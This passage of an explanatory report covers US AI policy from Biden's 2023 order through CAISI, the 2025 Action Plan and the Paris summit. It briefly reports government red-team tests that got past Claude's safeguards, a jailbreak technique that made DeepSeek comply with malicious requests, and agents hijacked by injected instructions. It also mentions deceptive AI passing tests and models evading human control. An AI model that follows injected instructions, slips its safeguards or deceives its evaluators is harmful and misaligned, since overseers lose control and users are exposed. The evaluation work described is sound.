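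Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, including each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At 40% of that speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve, it would need about a month. Reaching the threshold would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, based on the chip speed given in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

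### Compute as a measure of danger

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for these thresholds. Models trained with more compute had tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or fail. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so small firms stay below the threshold. No rival measure had all these advantages. Tests of a model's abilities measure what worries governments more directly, but nobody can run them before training starts.

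*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk, and that compute is further removed from risk than capabilities are. Both this paper and the work cited above therefore recommend compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and both found that the order mostly used it this way. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the order and attaches heavier duties to it. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

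Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute was a poor guide to risk and that fixed thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of thresholds as a first filter, though they agreed that better algorithms would weaken the link between a given threshold and a given level of risk. They expected this to happen gradually. Researchers still disagreed in October 2025, when *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some favoured well-designed compute thresholds, some opposed any, and some would accept them in combination with more direct measures of risk.

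*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls, ranging from a little under threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take under 4 × 10^24 three years later, well below even the European threshold.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Willison (2025) had earlier reproduced a note in which the writer Ethan Mollick reported being told by Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model. If the 2023 threshold had still applied in 2026, Anthropic could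 have released some of the world's most capable models without reporting them.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the important ones. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Whether they did is a guess, because Anthropic has not published the figures. If they did, the old threshold would still have covered them but missed strong models just below it.

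Developers have also found ways to improve a model after its main training run, called pretraining. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later stages usually used about 1% as much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports evidence against this advice from Kaplan's post. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. However, counting the later stages would not have fixed the 10^26 threshold, because Kaplan's figure already includes them, as an Anthropic employee confirmed according to backslashN.

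A user can raise a finished model's performance further by giving it more computing time for each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below a training threshold match models above it. An older model may be unable to make good use of most of the extra compute, but a regulator who wanted to include this effect would still need a threshold that depended on how people use the model.

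Biden had told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, so officials could have lowered them, but lower thresholds would have covered a growing number of ordinary models along with the efficient leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 81 models above 10^26 operations and 165 above 10^25. Compute was a sensible filter in 2023, when no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations and the next generation was expected to, but by late 2026 it was a poor one on its own. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring, and the US order of June 2026 uses a threshold of cyber capability.

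### Objections at the time

Lobbyists for technology companies complained that the order was burdensome, and the trade group NetChoice warned that it would keep new competitors out of the market. That warning was hard to defend for the reporting rules in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The warning was more plausible as a prediction, because cheaper computing would have brought smaller companies over a fixed reporting threshold.

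Republicans in Congress questioned the order's legal authority, and in March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology in peacetime. Defenders answered that the act lets the government collect information about industries that matter to defence, and that the Commerce Department had long used it for surveys. This answer works well for a request about who holds a model's weights, but less well for a standing duty to report safety tests, which looks more like regulation. The order's phrase "continuous availability" seems chosen to bring safety within a law about supply. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

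The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the order's attention to discrimination but wanted firmer limits on police and national security uses of AI. Biden had left military and intelligence systems to a later memorandum. The administration could reply that a president cannot write a new civil rights law but can directly change how government agencies, which are large users of AI, use it. This explains the weak provisions on private employers and landlords, but not the delay over national security, where the president's authority is strongest.

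### What agencies had done by January 2025

Agencies completed much of the paperwork on time. In March 2024 the White House budget office told departments to appoint chief AI officers and adopt safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The Commerce Department's report on downloadable models, published in July, advised monitoring their risks rather than restricting them. Biden signed the promised national security memorandum in October.

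The reporting system remained unfinished. Commerce used the Defense Production Act to demand information from leading developers early in 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. By January 2025 it had adopted neither that rule nor the one on foreign cloud customers, and NIST's guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models were still a draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run compute-based reporting systems, but concedes that nobody tested the accuracy of such reports against companies trying to evade them. Even this limited credit is generous, because neither permanent rule took effect.

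#### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department placed the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced in London, inside NIST. The order does not mention the institute, but it directed NIST to write guidance on testing, and the institute took over much of that work. In February 2024 Commerce appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director and launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop methods. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million that year, while Sunak had given its British counterpart £100 million.

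In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute could recommend changes to a model but could not delay its release.

The institute then worked with UK AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December. The tests covered biology, hacking and the models' ability to do software and AI development. The testers also tried to get round Claude's built-in safeguards, and succeeded in most cases. In November the institute hosted the first meeting of the international network that leaders had planned in Seoul.

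President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. The testing agreements did not depend on the order and stayed in place.

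## The revocation of the 2023 order and the US policy that replaced it

In his first week back in office, Trump changed federal AI policy with two executive orders that commentators often confuse. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy and began a review of everything agencies had done under the old one. The difference had practical consequences because offices and memos that resulted from Biden's order could remain in place after he revoked it.

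### Two orders in one week

Order 14148 is hardly about AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces its list of 78 revoked orders and memoranda, in which Biden's AI order appears between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump gave reasons for the list as a whole, citing diversity programmes, immigration, inflation and "climate extremism", but not AI. The Republicans had given more specific reasons in their 2024 election platform, where they promised to repeal the AI order, calling it "dangerous" and claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

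In Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also wrote that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", which probably explains the confusion over which order revoked Biden's 2023 order, since the operative sections of Order 14179 revoke nothing. Trump instead told three White House advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. He allowed 180 days for an AI action plan and 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI.

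The Trump administration would keep or drop Biden-era measures according to their effect on American dominance in AI, and safety was not a criterion. But national security was one of the stated purposes of that dominance, so officials who wanted to keep testing models could argue that testing served national security.

### What lapsed and what survived

The reporting duties ended at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters no longer had to report to the government. The Commerce Department had no permanent rule that would have kept the duties in place. Trump's first-day freeze on new regulations also stopped the two rules the department had proposed, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* by Americans for Responsible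 Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the AI Safety Institute.

By May 2025, one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, according to an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cited. xAI released Grok-3 in February, four weeks after the reporting requirement ended. The Commerce Department may have learned of the model while the order was in force, but by the release it could no longer require xAI to share safety test results.

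The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that repealing the 2023 order had little substantive effect because agencies had essentially completed their tasks. This is fair for one-off reports and guidance, but not for the reporting duties, which were useful only if they continued as new models appeared.

| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' and cluster owners' reports | Lapsed on 20 January 2025 | Biden's order had imposed them |
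| Proposed rules on reporting and on foreign cloud customers | Frozen | Commerce had adopted neither |
| Finished reports and technical guidance | Stayed in circulation, subject to review | The work was complete |
| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten in April 2025, with most of the content kept | Congress requires guidance on this subject |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued, with a new name from June 2025 | Commerce had founded it under its own powers |
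| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued, later renegotiated | They were voluntary contracts |

ARI had thought the safeguards on agencies' use of AI were among the policies most likely to be dropped, because Biden's budget office had written them around the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Trump's budget office merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept most of the requirements. An agency still had to test such a system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, and let people intervene. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity more striking than the change. The new memo also required agencies to publicly disclose any exemption they granted. But it dropped election infrastructure from the list of sensitive uses and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April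 2026.

Rules on federal agencies' use of AI survived partly because statutes from 2020 and 2022 require the budget office to guide agencies on AI, whoever is president. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the GAO, which audits for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, drawn from statutes, Trump's own orders and budget office memos. A federal agency that used AI to decide who received a benefit therefore still had to follow detailed rules, while a company training the most powerful model in the world had to follow almost none.

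### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave his reason in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

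Lutnick's complaint was inaccurate as a description of the institute he was renaming, which had no power to regulate anyone. It fits the wider Republican case against Biden's order better.

The new remit kept the central task of evaluating, under voluntary agreements with developers, AI capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The first two had also been the main concerns of the governments at Bletchley. Lutnick did not list loss of control, whereas Biden's order had at least mentioned the evasion of human control. The phrase "such as" leaves room for it, but it would have been hard to establish as a "demonstrable" risk.

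Lutnick also gave CAISI work that had little to do with how dangerous any model was. It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, check adversaries' systems for back doors and other covert behaviour, and track how widely people adopt foreign systems. It was also to advocate abroad for the industry whose risks it measures, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of technical standards.

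The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place, and an official told Axios that both were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI at the same time. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies.

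Cooperation with other governments' institutes also continued. NIST lists joint work between CAISI and its British counterpart, and publications by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, which leaders had planned in Seoul as a network of safety institutes, has also dropped "safety" from its name.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three of his advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. The plan describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race.

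The White House argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would win the AI race, because that country would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, widespread use of American AI matters as much as having the best model. The White House wanted to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications so that allies would not come to depend on a rival's. It supported models that anyone can download, partly for their "geostrategic value". At home, it identified slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle and called for a "try-first" culture. The policy framed AI as an opportunity, but supported that framing with the security argument that the United States must adopt AI quickly because its rivals will.

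On this view, regulation would make the country lose its lead. The White House said that Biden's order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime" and asked the budget office to help agencies find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It wanted a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, to check whether any relied on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies were to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money, although the White House said that it did not wish to interfere with "prudent" laws. It asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. To speed up data centre construction, it proposed exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land. These were recommendations, and each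 needed a further agency decision to take effect.

The White House wanted stricter rules on chip exports and synthetic DNA. It proposed new export controls on parts for chip-making machines, and the use of technology to check that advanced chips had not ended up in hostile countries. It also wanted to go beyond Biden's screening requirement for synthetic DNA by enforcing screening "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration was therefore willing to impose duties where it saw a specific route to a weapon or a strategic loss.

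#### Interpretability and control

At Bletchley, governments had said that frontier models were dangerous because nobody fully understood their abilities. A less noticed part of the White House plan made nearly the same point. It called the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and added that even specialists often cannot explain a particular output, which makes a system's behaviour hard to predict.

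America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, described unpredictability as a problem because it made advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness against inputs designed to make them fail.

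Someone worried about deceptive alignment would ask for much the same research as the plan does, but the stated purpose could affect which projects get funded. An army wants to know that a system will work in combat and resist enemy tampering. A deceptive system could pass tests for both, and the plan does not raise that possibility for American models.

#### Tests for national security risks

The White House was more direct about misuse, warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and asked federal agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock put this passage first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action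 Plan* (2025), and noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

The White House justified testing American models by arguing that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. An evaluator who follows this reasoning studies an American model to learn what a hostile state will later be able to do. Evaluators still measure the model's capability, as they did at Bletchley, but the danger comes from abroad. This reasoning makes a good case for testing but does little to justify placing any duty on the American developer.

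### Bias, science and state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the day the plan appeared. It requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, though there is no agreed test for ideological neutrality. According to GAO, the budget office had until 20 November 2025 to tell agencies how to apply these principles to contracts, and the guidance came out in December. The order frames AI as a product that the government buys to its own specifications. The order does not bind companies that sell only to private buyers, but Brookings had observed of the April memos that suppliers rarely keep separate standards for public and private clients. The administration had objected to censorship under Biden, yet it made the content of a model's answers a condition of sale to federal agencies.

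In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a scientific programme, by executive order. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The comparison was about national effort and speed, and was not a warning that AI itself was dangerous, unlike the extinction statement's reference to nuclear war. Trump told the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, though any new money would have to come from Congress. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including several leading AI developers.

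With no comprehensive federal law on AI, states were writing their own. By late April 2025, at least 48 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to suspend state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure.

Trump then acted alone, signing an order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he used indirect means. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. It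 was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own purchases of AI, but Trump made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. California had passed one in September, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

In the legislative framework it published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children online and to replace state laws it considered burdensome with a single national standard. It opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI, and it wanted national security agencies to have enough technical expertise to understand frontier models. The framework had no legal force, and state laws stayed valid unless a court or Congress decided otherwise.

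### Was frontier risk abandoned or renamed?

Observers disagreed about the new policy as soon as Lutnick renamed the institute. In an opinion article listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Chris MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. ARI had reason to hope for continuity, since in January it had warned against closing the only federal body set up to test frontier models. It had also predicted then that the institute would get a new name stressing innovation and American leadership.

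The documents mostly support MacKenzie on misuse. Lutnick's remit and the Action Plan both direct CAISI to test for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service described the change as a shift of focus from safety to security, which is more accurate than "abandoned" or "continued". Carvao is right about accountability. Trump removed the duty to report, tried to stop states from creating their own duties, and let developers decide whether the government would see their models. The documents include a research programme on loss of control but no instruction to test for it.

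Staffing is less informative. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department's statement on CAISI gives neither a budget nor a number of staff. By May 2026 CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall, who according to MeriTalk called rigorous and independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI. The best indirect evidence of CAISI's capacity is the volume of its work. Tom's Hardware reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. This shows that CAISI was operating, but an "assessment" may take anything from a few days to several months, so the number does not measure their depth.

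CAISI's published evaluations show a clearer change. The institute's published results in 2024 were for American models, whereas CAISI's most prominent publications have been about Chinese ones. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. When testers tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions during a task, agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the American models.

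These safety findings are useful to any company choosing a model. They are not about the frontier, though, because CAISI also concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind the best American models on almost every benchmark. Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates", and CAISI had also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Neither fact makes the measurements wrong, but readers have more reason to check a comparison made by a body tasked with promoting one side.

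NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December 2025 and was more restrained. CAISI found that the model, made by Moonshot AI, was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but still behind the leading American models. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40% of the tasks, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The published tests covered hacking, software, science and mathematics, but not biological or chemical weapons, two of the three risks Lutnick had named, perhaps because detailed results could help an attacker. In a third evaluation, which NIST dates to April 2026, CAISI again tested a DeepSeek model.

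CAISI did test American models in 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within a day. This work is valuable and fits the institute's original purpose. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to describe it. Most of the 40 assessments have no public result, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI found something serious or whether a developer ever changed its plans in response.

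The evidence favours the view that Trump kept the government's focus on people misusing frontier AI. Tests of whether a model could help hackers or weapon-makers, foreign or domestic, fitted a policy of dominance and survived the change of president. The risk of a model acting against its own operators fitted that policy badly and nearly disappeared from the government's instructions. The May 2026 agreements are weaker evidence of continuity than they appear, because CAISI signed them after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in April. Before then, CAISI had announced such agreements with only two American developers, both inherited from Biden, and it had no power to require tests from any others.

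## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026

Vice President JD Vance presented the new American policy in Paris on 11 February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump had made AI dominance its aim. He was speaking at the third international AI summit, which France hosted with India as co-chair. The French had spent months planning a meeting about investment, public services and access to AI for poorer countries, so they had begun shifting their focus to AI's opportunities before Vance arrived.

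### From "safety" to "action"

The British had called their meeting the AI Safety Summit. The South Koreans dropped "safety" from the name of theirs, and the French replaced it with "action". *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI and adds that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than risk management. He had commercial reasons for this, since France has Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of language models, and nuclear power stations that produce the steady electricity data centres need.

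French officials described their purpose more broadly. The foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* says they wanted scientific foundations, solutions and standards for "more sustainable AI" in the public interest. They divided the programme into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk came under trust, as did a planned discussion of the new International AI Safety Report. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 at Bletchley Park. Trade unions and campaigners, who had complained of exclusion in 2023, had a larger role, but a meeting of that size is poorly suited to negotiating technical limits on models.

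"Public interest AI" means systems and data that many people would find useful but companies have little reason to fund, such as speech recognition for a language with few speakers. France and its partners launched a foundation, Current AI, to support such work. They also favoured open models, which anyone can download and adapt, partly because these let small countries and firms avoid depending on American suppliers. But users can strip out an open model's safeguards, a problem the summit's final statement does not mention.

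On energy, the French special envoy Anne Bouverot acknowledged in her opening address that AI's current path was unsustainable. France's ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners in a coalition on AI's environmental effects, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory to track AI's electricity use, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reported that it would open on 10 April. The coalition and the observatory are ways to discuss and measure the problem, but they do not limit what a data centre may consume.

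After the Seoul summit, people who worried about frontier risk had expected something more exact from Paris, because ministers had hoped to have proposals on shared risk thresholds ready by then. Under such a threshold, a model might be considered too dangerous to release without further safeguards if it gave a biology student substantial help in making a pathogen. A state institute could then test any company's model against the same threshold. Several of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds did so in time for Paris, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in early February. But the governments agreed on no common thresholds there, so each company continued to judge its models by its own definition of "severe".

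### Public money and private pledges

The largest numbers at the summit were for investment, and most of the money was not public.

| Announcement | Amount | Who was to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI in France | €109 billion | Mostly private and foreign investors, including €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion over five years | Companies and private investors |
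| InvestAI, from the European Commission | €200 billion | The €150 billion above, plus €50 billion of public money |
| Current AI | $400 million | Governments, foundations and companies |

Adding these figures together would count the €150 billion twice. The Commission also planned to take its first contributions to InvestAI from existing EU programmes, so not all of the €50 billion was new money. About €20 billion of the total was for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models.

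The French figure has caused similar confusion. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) later called it France's commitment, whereas The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) described it as private investment. "Private" is also slightly imprecise, since some of the money came from the United Arab Emirates, whose main investment funds are state-owned. Macron compared the sum with Stargate, an American data centre venture for which OpenAI and its partners had announced up to $500 billion in January. Both consisted of plans that investors could still delay or abandon.

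The foundation for public interest AI, the most distinctive French idea, received less than 0.5 per cent of what investors pledged for data centres and other AI business in France. A small fund can still do useful work on datasets and tools, which cost far less than training a frontier model. But the budgets suggest that the summit was mainly about attracting industry.

### The Paris statement

The governments' main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and international coordination. Safety appears in the second priority as one of seven qualities AI should have. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement in English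 with a list of signatories.

Safety gets more attention near the end, where the signatories say the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those "to information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content. They do not mention frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and do not take up the thresholds ministers had discussed in Seoul.

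The statement is more specific about other matters. It lists nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, as founders of the public interest platform. The signatories supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed a commitment, made at the United Nations in 2024, to launch a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Both now exist, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The signatories created neither, but their support shows that they wanted more international governance of AI, covering more than frontier risk.

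#### Who signed

News reports gave different numbers of signatories, mostly because they counted different things on different dates. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which appears to be the first release, has 73 entries. It includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and mixes countries with 15 organisations, such as the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and Sciences Po, a French university. A corrected list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian copy matches the corrected list.

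The official count of signatories for 11 February is 58 countries and two international bodies. Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two bodies, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories in all. Both higher figures probably include late additions, since the French presidency had told Reuters that more countries might sign.

China, India and all 27 EU members signed. Six of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit are missing from the corrected list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American absences mattered most, because those two countries had created the first safety institutes and most of the leading developers were based in the United States.

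### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The two governments refused for different reasons, although CEPA later did not distinguish between them. The United States gave no immediate explanation, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Vance's speech that day is the best evidence of what the administration disliked. The statement also contained much that Trump was opposing elsewhere, such as a larger role for the UN, attention to gender equality and a promise to make AI sustainable "for people and the planet". He had begun withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office. It is a reasonable guess that he would not have signed the statement even if he had liked its passages on AI safety.

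The British government at first said only that it would sign initiatives that were in the national interest. It later explained that it agreed with much of the statement but thought it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The Americans seem to have found the statement too ambitious in the wrong areas.

The Paris statement partly supports the British complaint about security. A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the omission of military AI was to be expected. But the governments at Bletchley discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons within the same limit, because a civilian chatbot might help with both. On governance, the Paris signatories listed subjects for "global reflection", from safety to intellectual property, but did not say who should act on them or how.

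Britain also had a diplomatic reason to stay close to Washington, and many commentators assumed this was its real motive. Starmer's spokesperson denied knowing the American position. No public evidence settles the question, but Britain's conduct in New Delhi a year later makes its official explanation harder to accept in full.

### Three speeches on regulation

Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four aims he announced: to make American AI the world's standard, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep ideological bias out of AI, and to follow a "pro-worker growth path". He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but thought governments had become too risk-averse just as a new industry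 was taking off.

Vance's most interesting argument was that when a very large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would protect the public or the company. A large firm can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot, so a costly rule may protect it from competition. This is a serious objection to rules that apply to every provider. It is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier models, since very few companies train them and a small challenger would be exempt. The Paris signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration, but they thought regulation could restrain the largest companies, while Vance expected it to entrench them.

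Vance then complained that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, a phrase that the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* also records. He criticised two European laws, on online platforms and on personal data, and said that the United States would not accept such treatment of its companies. This was partly a trade dispute. A European rule can burden an American exporter and still be good for Europeans, but Vance argued that such rules would also hurt Europe's own small firms. He also warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which most listeners took to mean China.

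Vance predicted that AI would make workers more productive and "never replace human beings", according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He refused to see AI as a purely disruptive technology that will "inevitably automate away our labor force", CIO Dive reported. He presented this as a commitment as well as a forecast, and promised American workers a voice in federal AI policy. The Paris signatories treated AI's effect on employment as something to measure. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned at the summit that productivity gains could turn AI into another "engine of inequality". Her concern is about who receives the gains, so it holds even if Vance is right that jobs will survive.

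The European leaders refused to follow Vance, but their views were closer to his than that refusal suggests. In his speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) said that Europe had been too slow for investors. He asked the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronize" with the rest of the world. According to The Brussels Times, he defended rules the next day as necessary for trust in AI.

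Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that the race for AI was far from over and announced InvestAI to help Europe compete in it. She defended the EU's AI Act on the grounds that people must have confidence in AI before they will use it, and that one law is easier for companies than 27 national ones. She also promised to cut red tape. Her argument about confidence treated safety as a means to adoption, as the OECD had done earlier. It does not address what a government should do about a risk that does not deter customers, such as a popular chatbot that can also help someone design a weapon.

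American and European leaders at the Paris summit wanted faster growth and lighter regulation. They differed over how much regulation to keep and whether Europeans could apply their rules to American companies. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described a three-way rift between American deregulation, European rules and Chinese state support. That describes the three systems reasonably well but overstates the disagreement in Paris.

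### Retreat or correction

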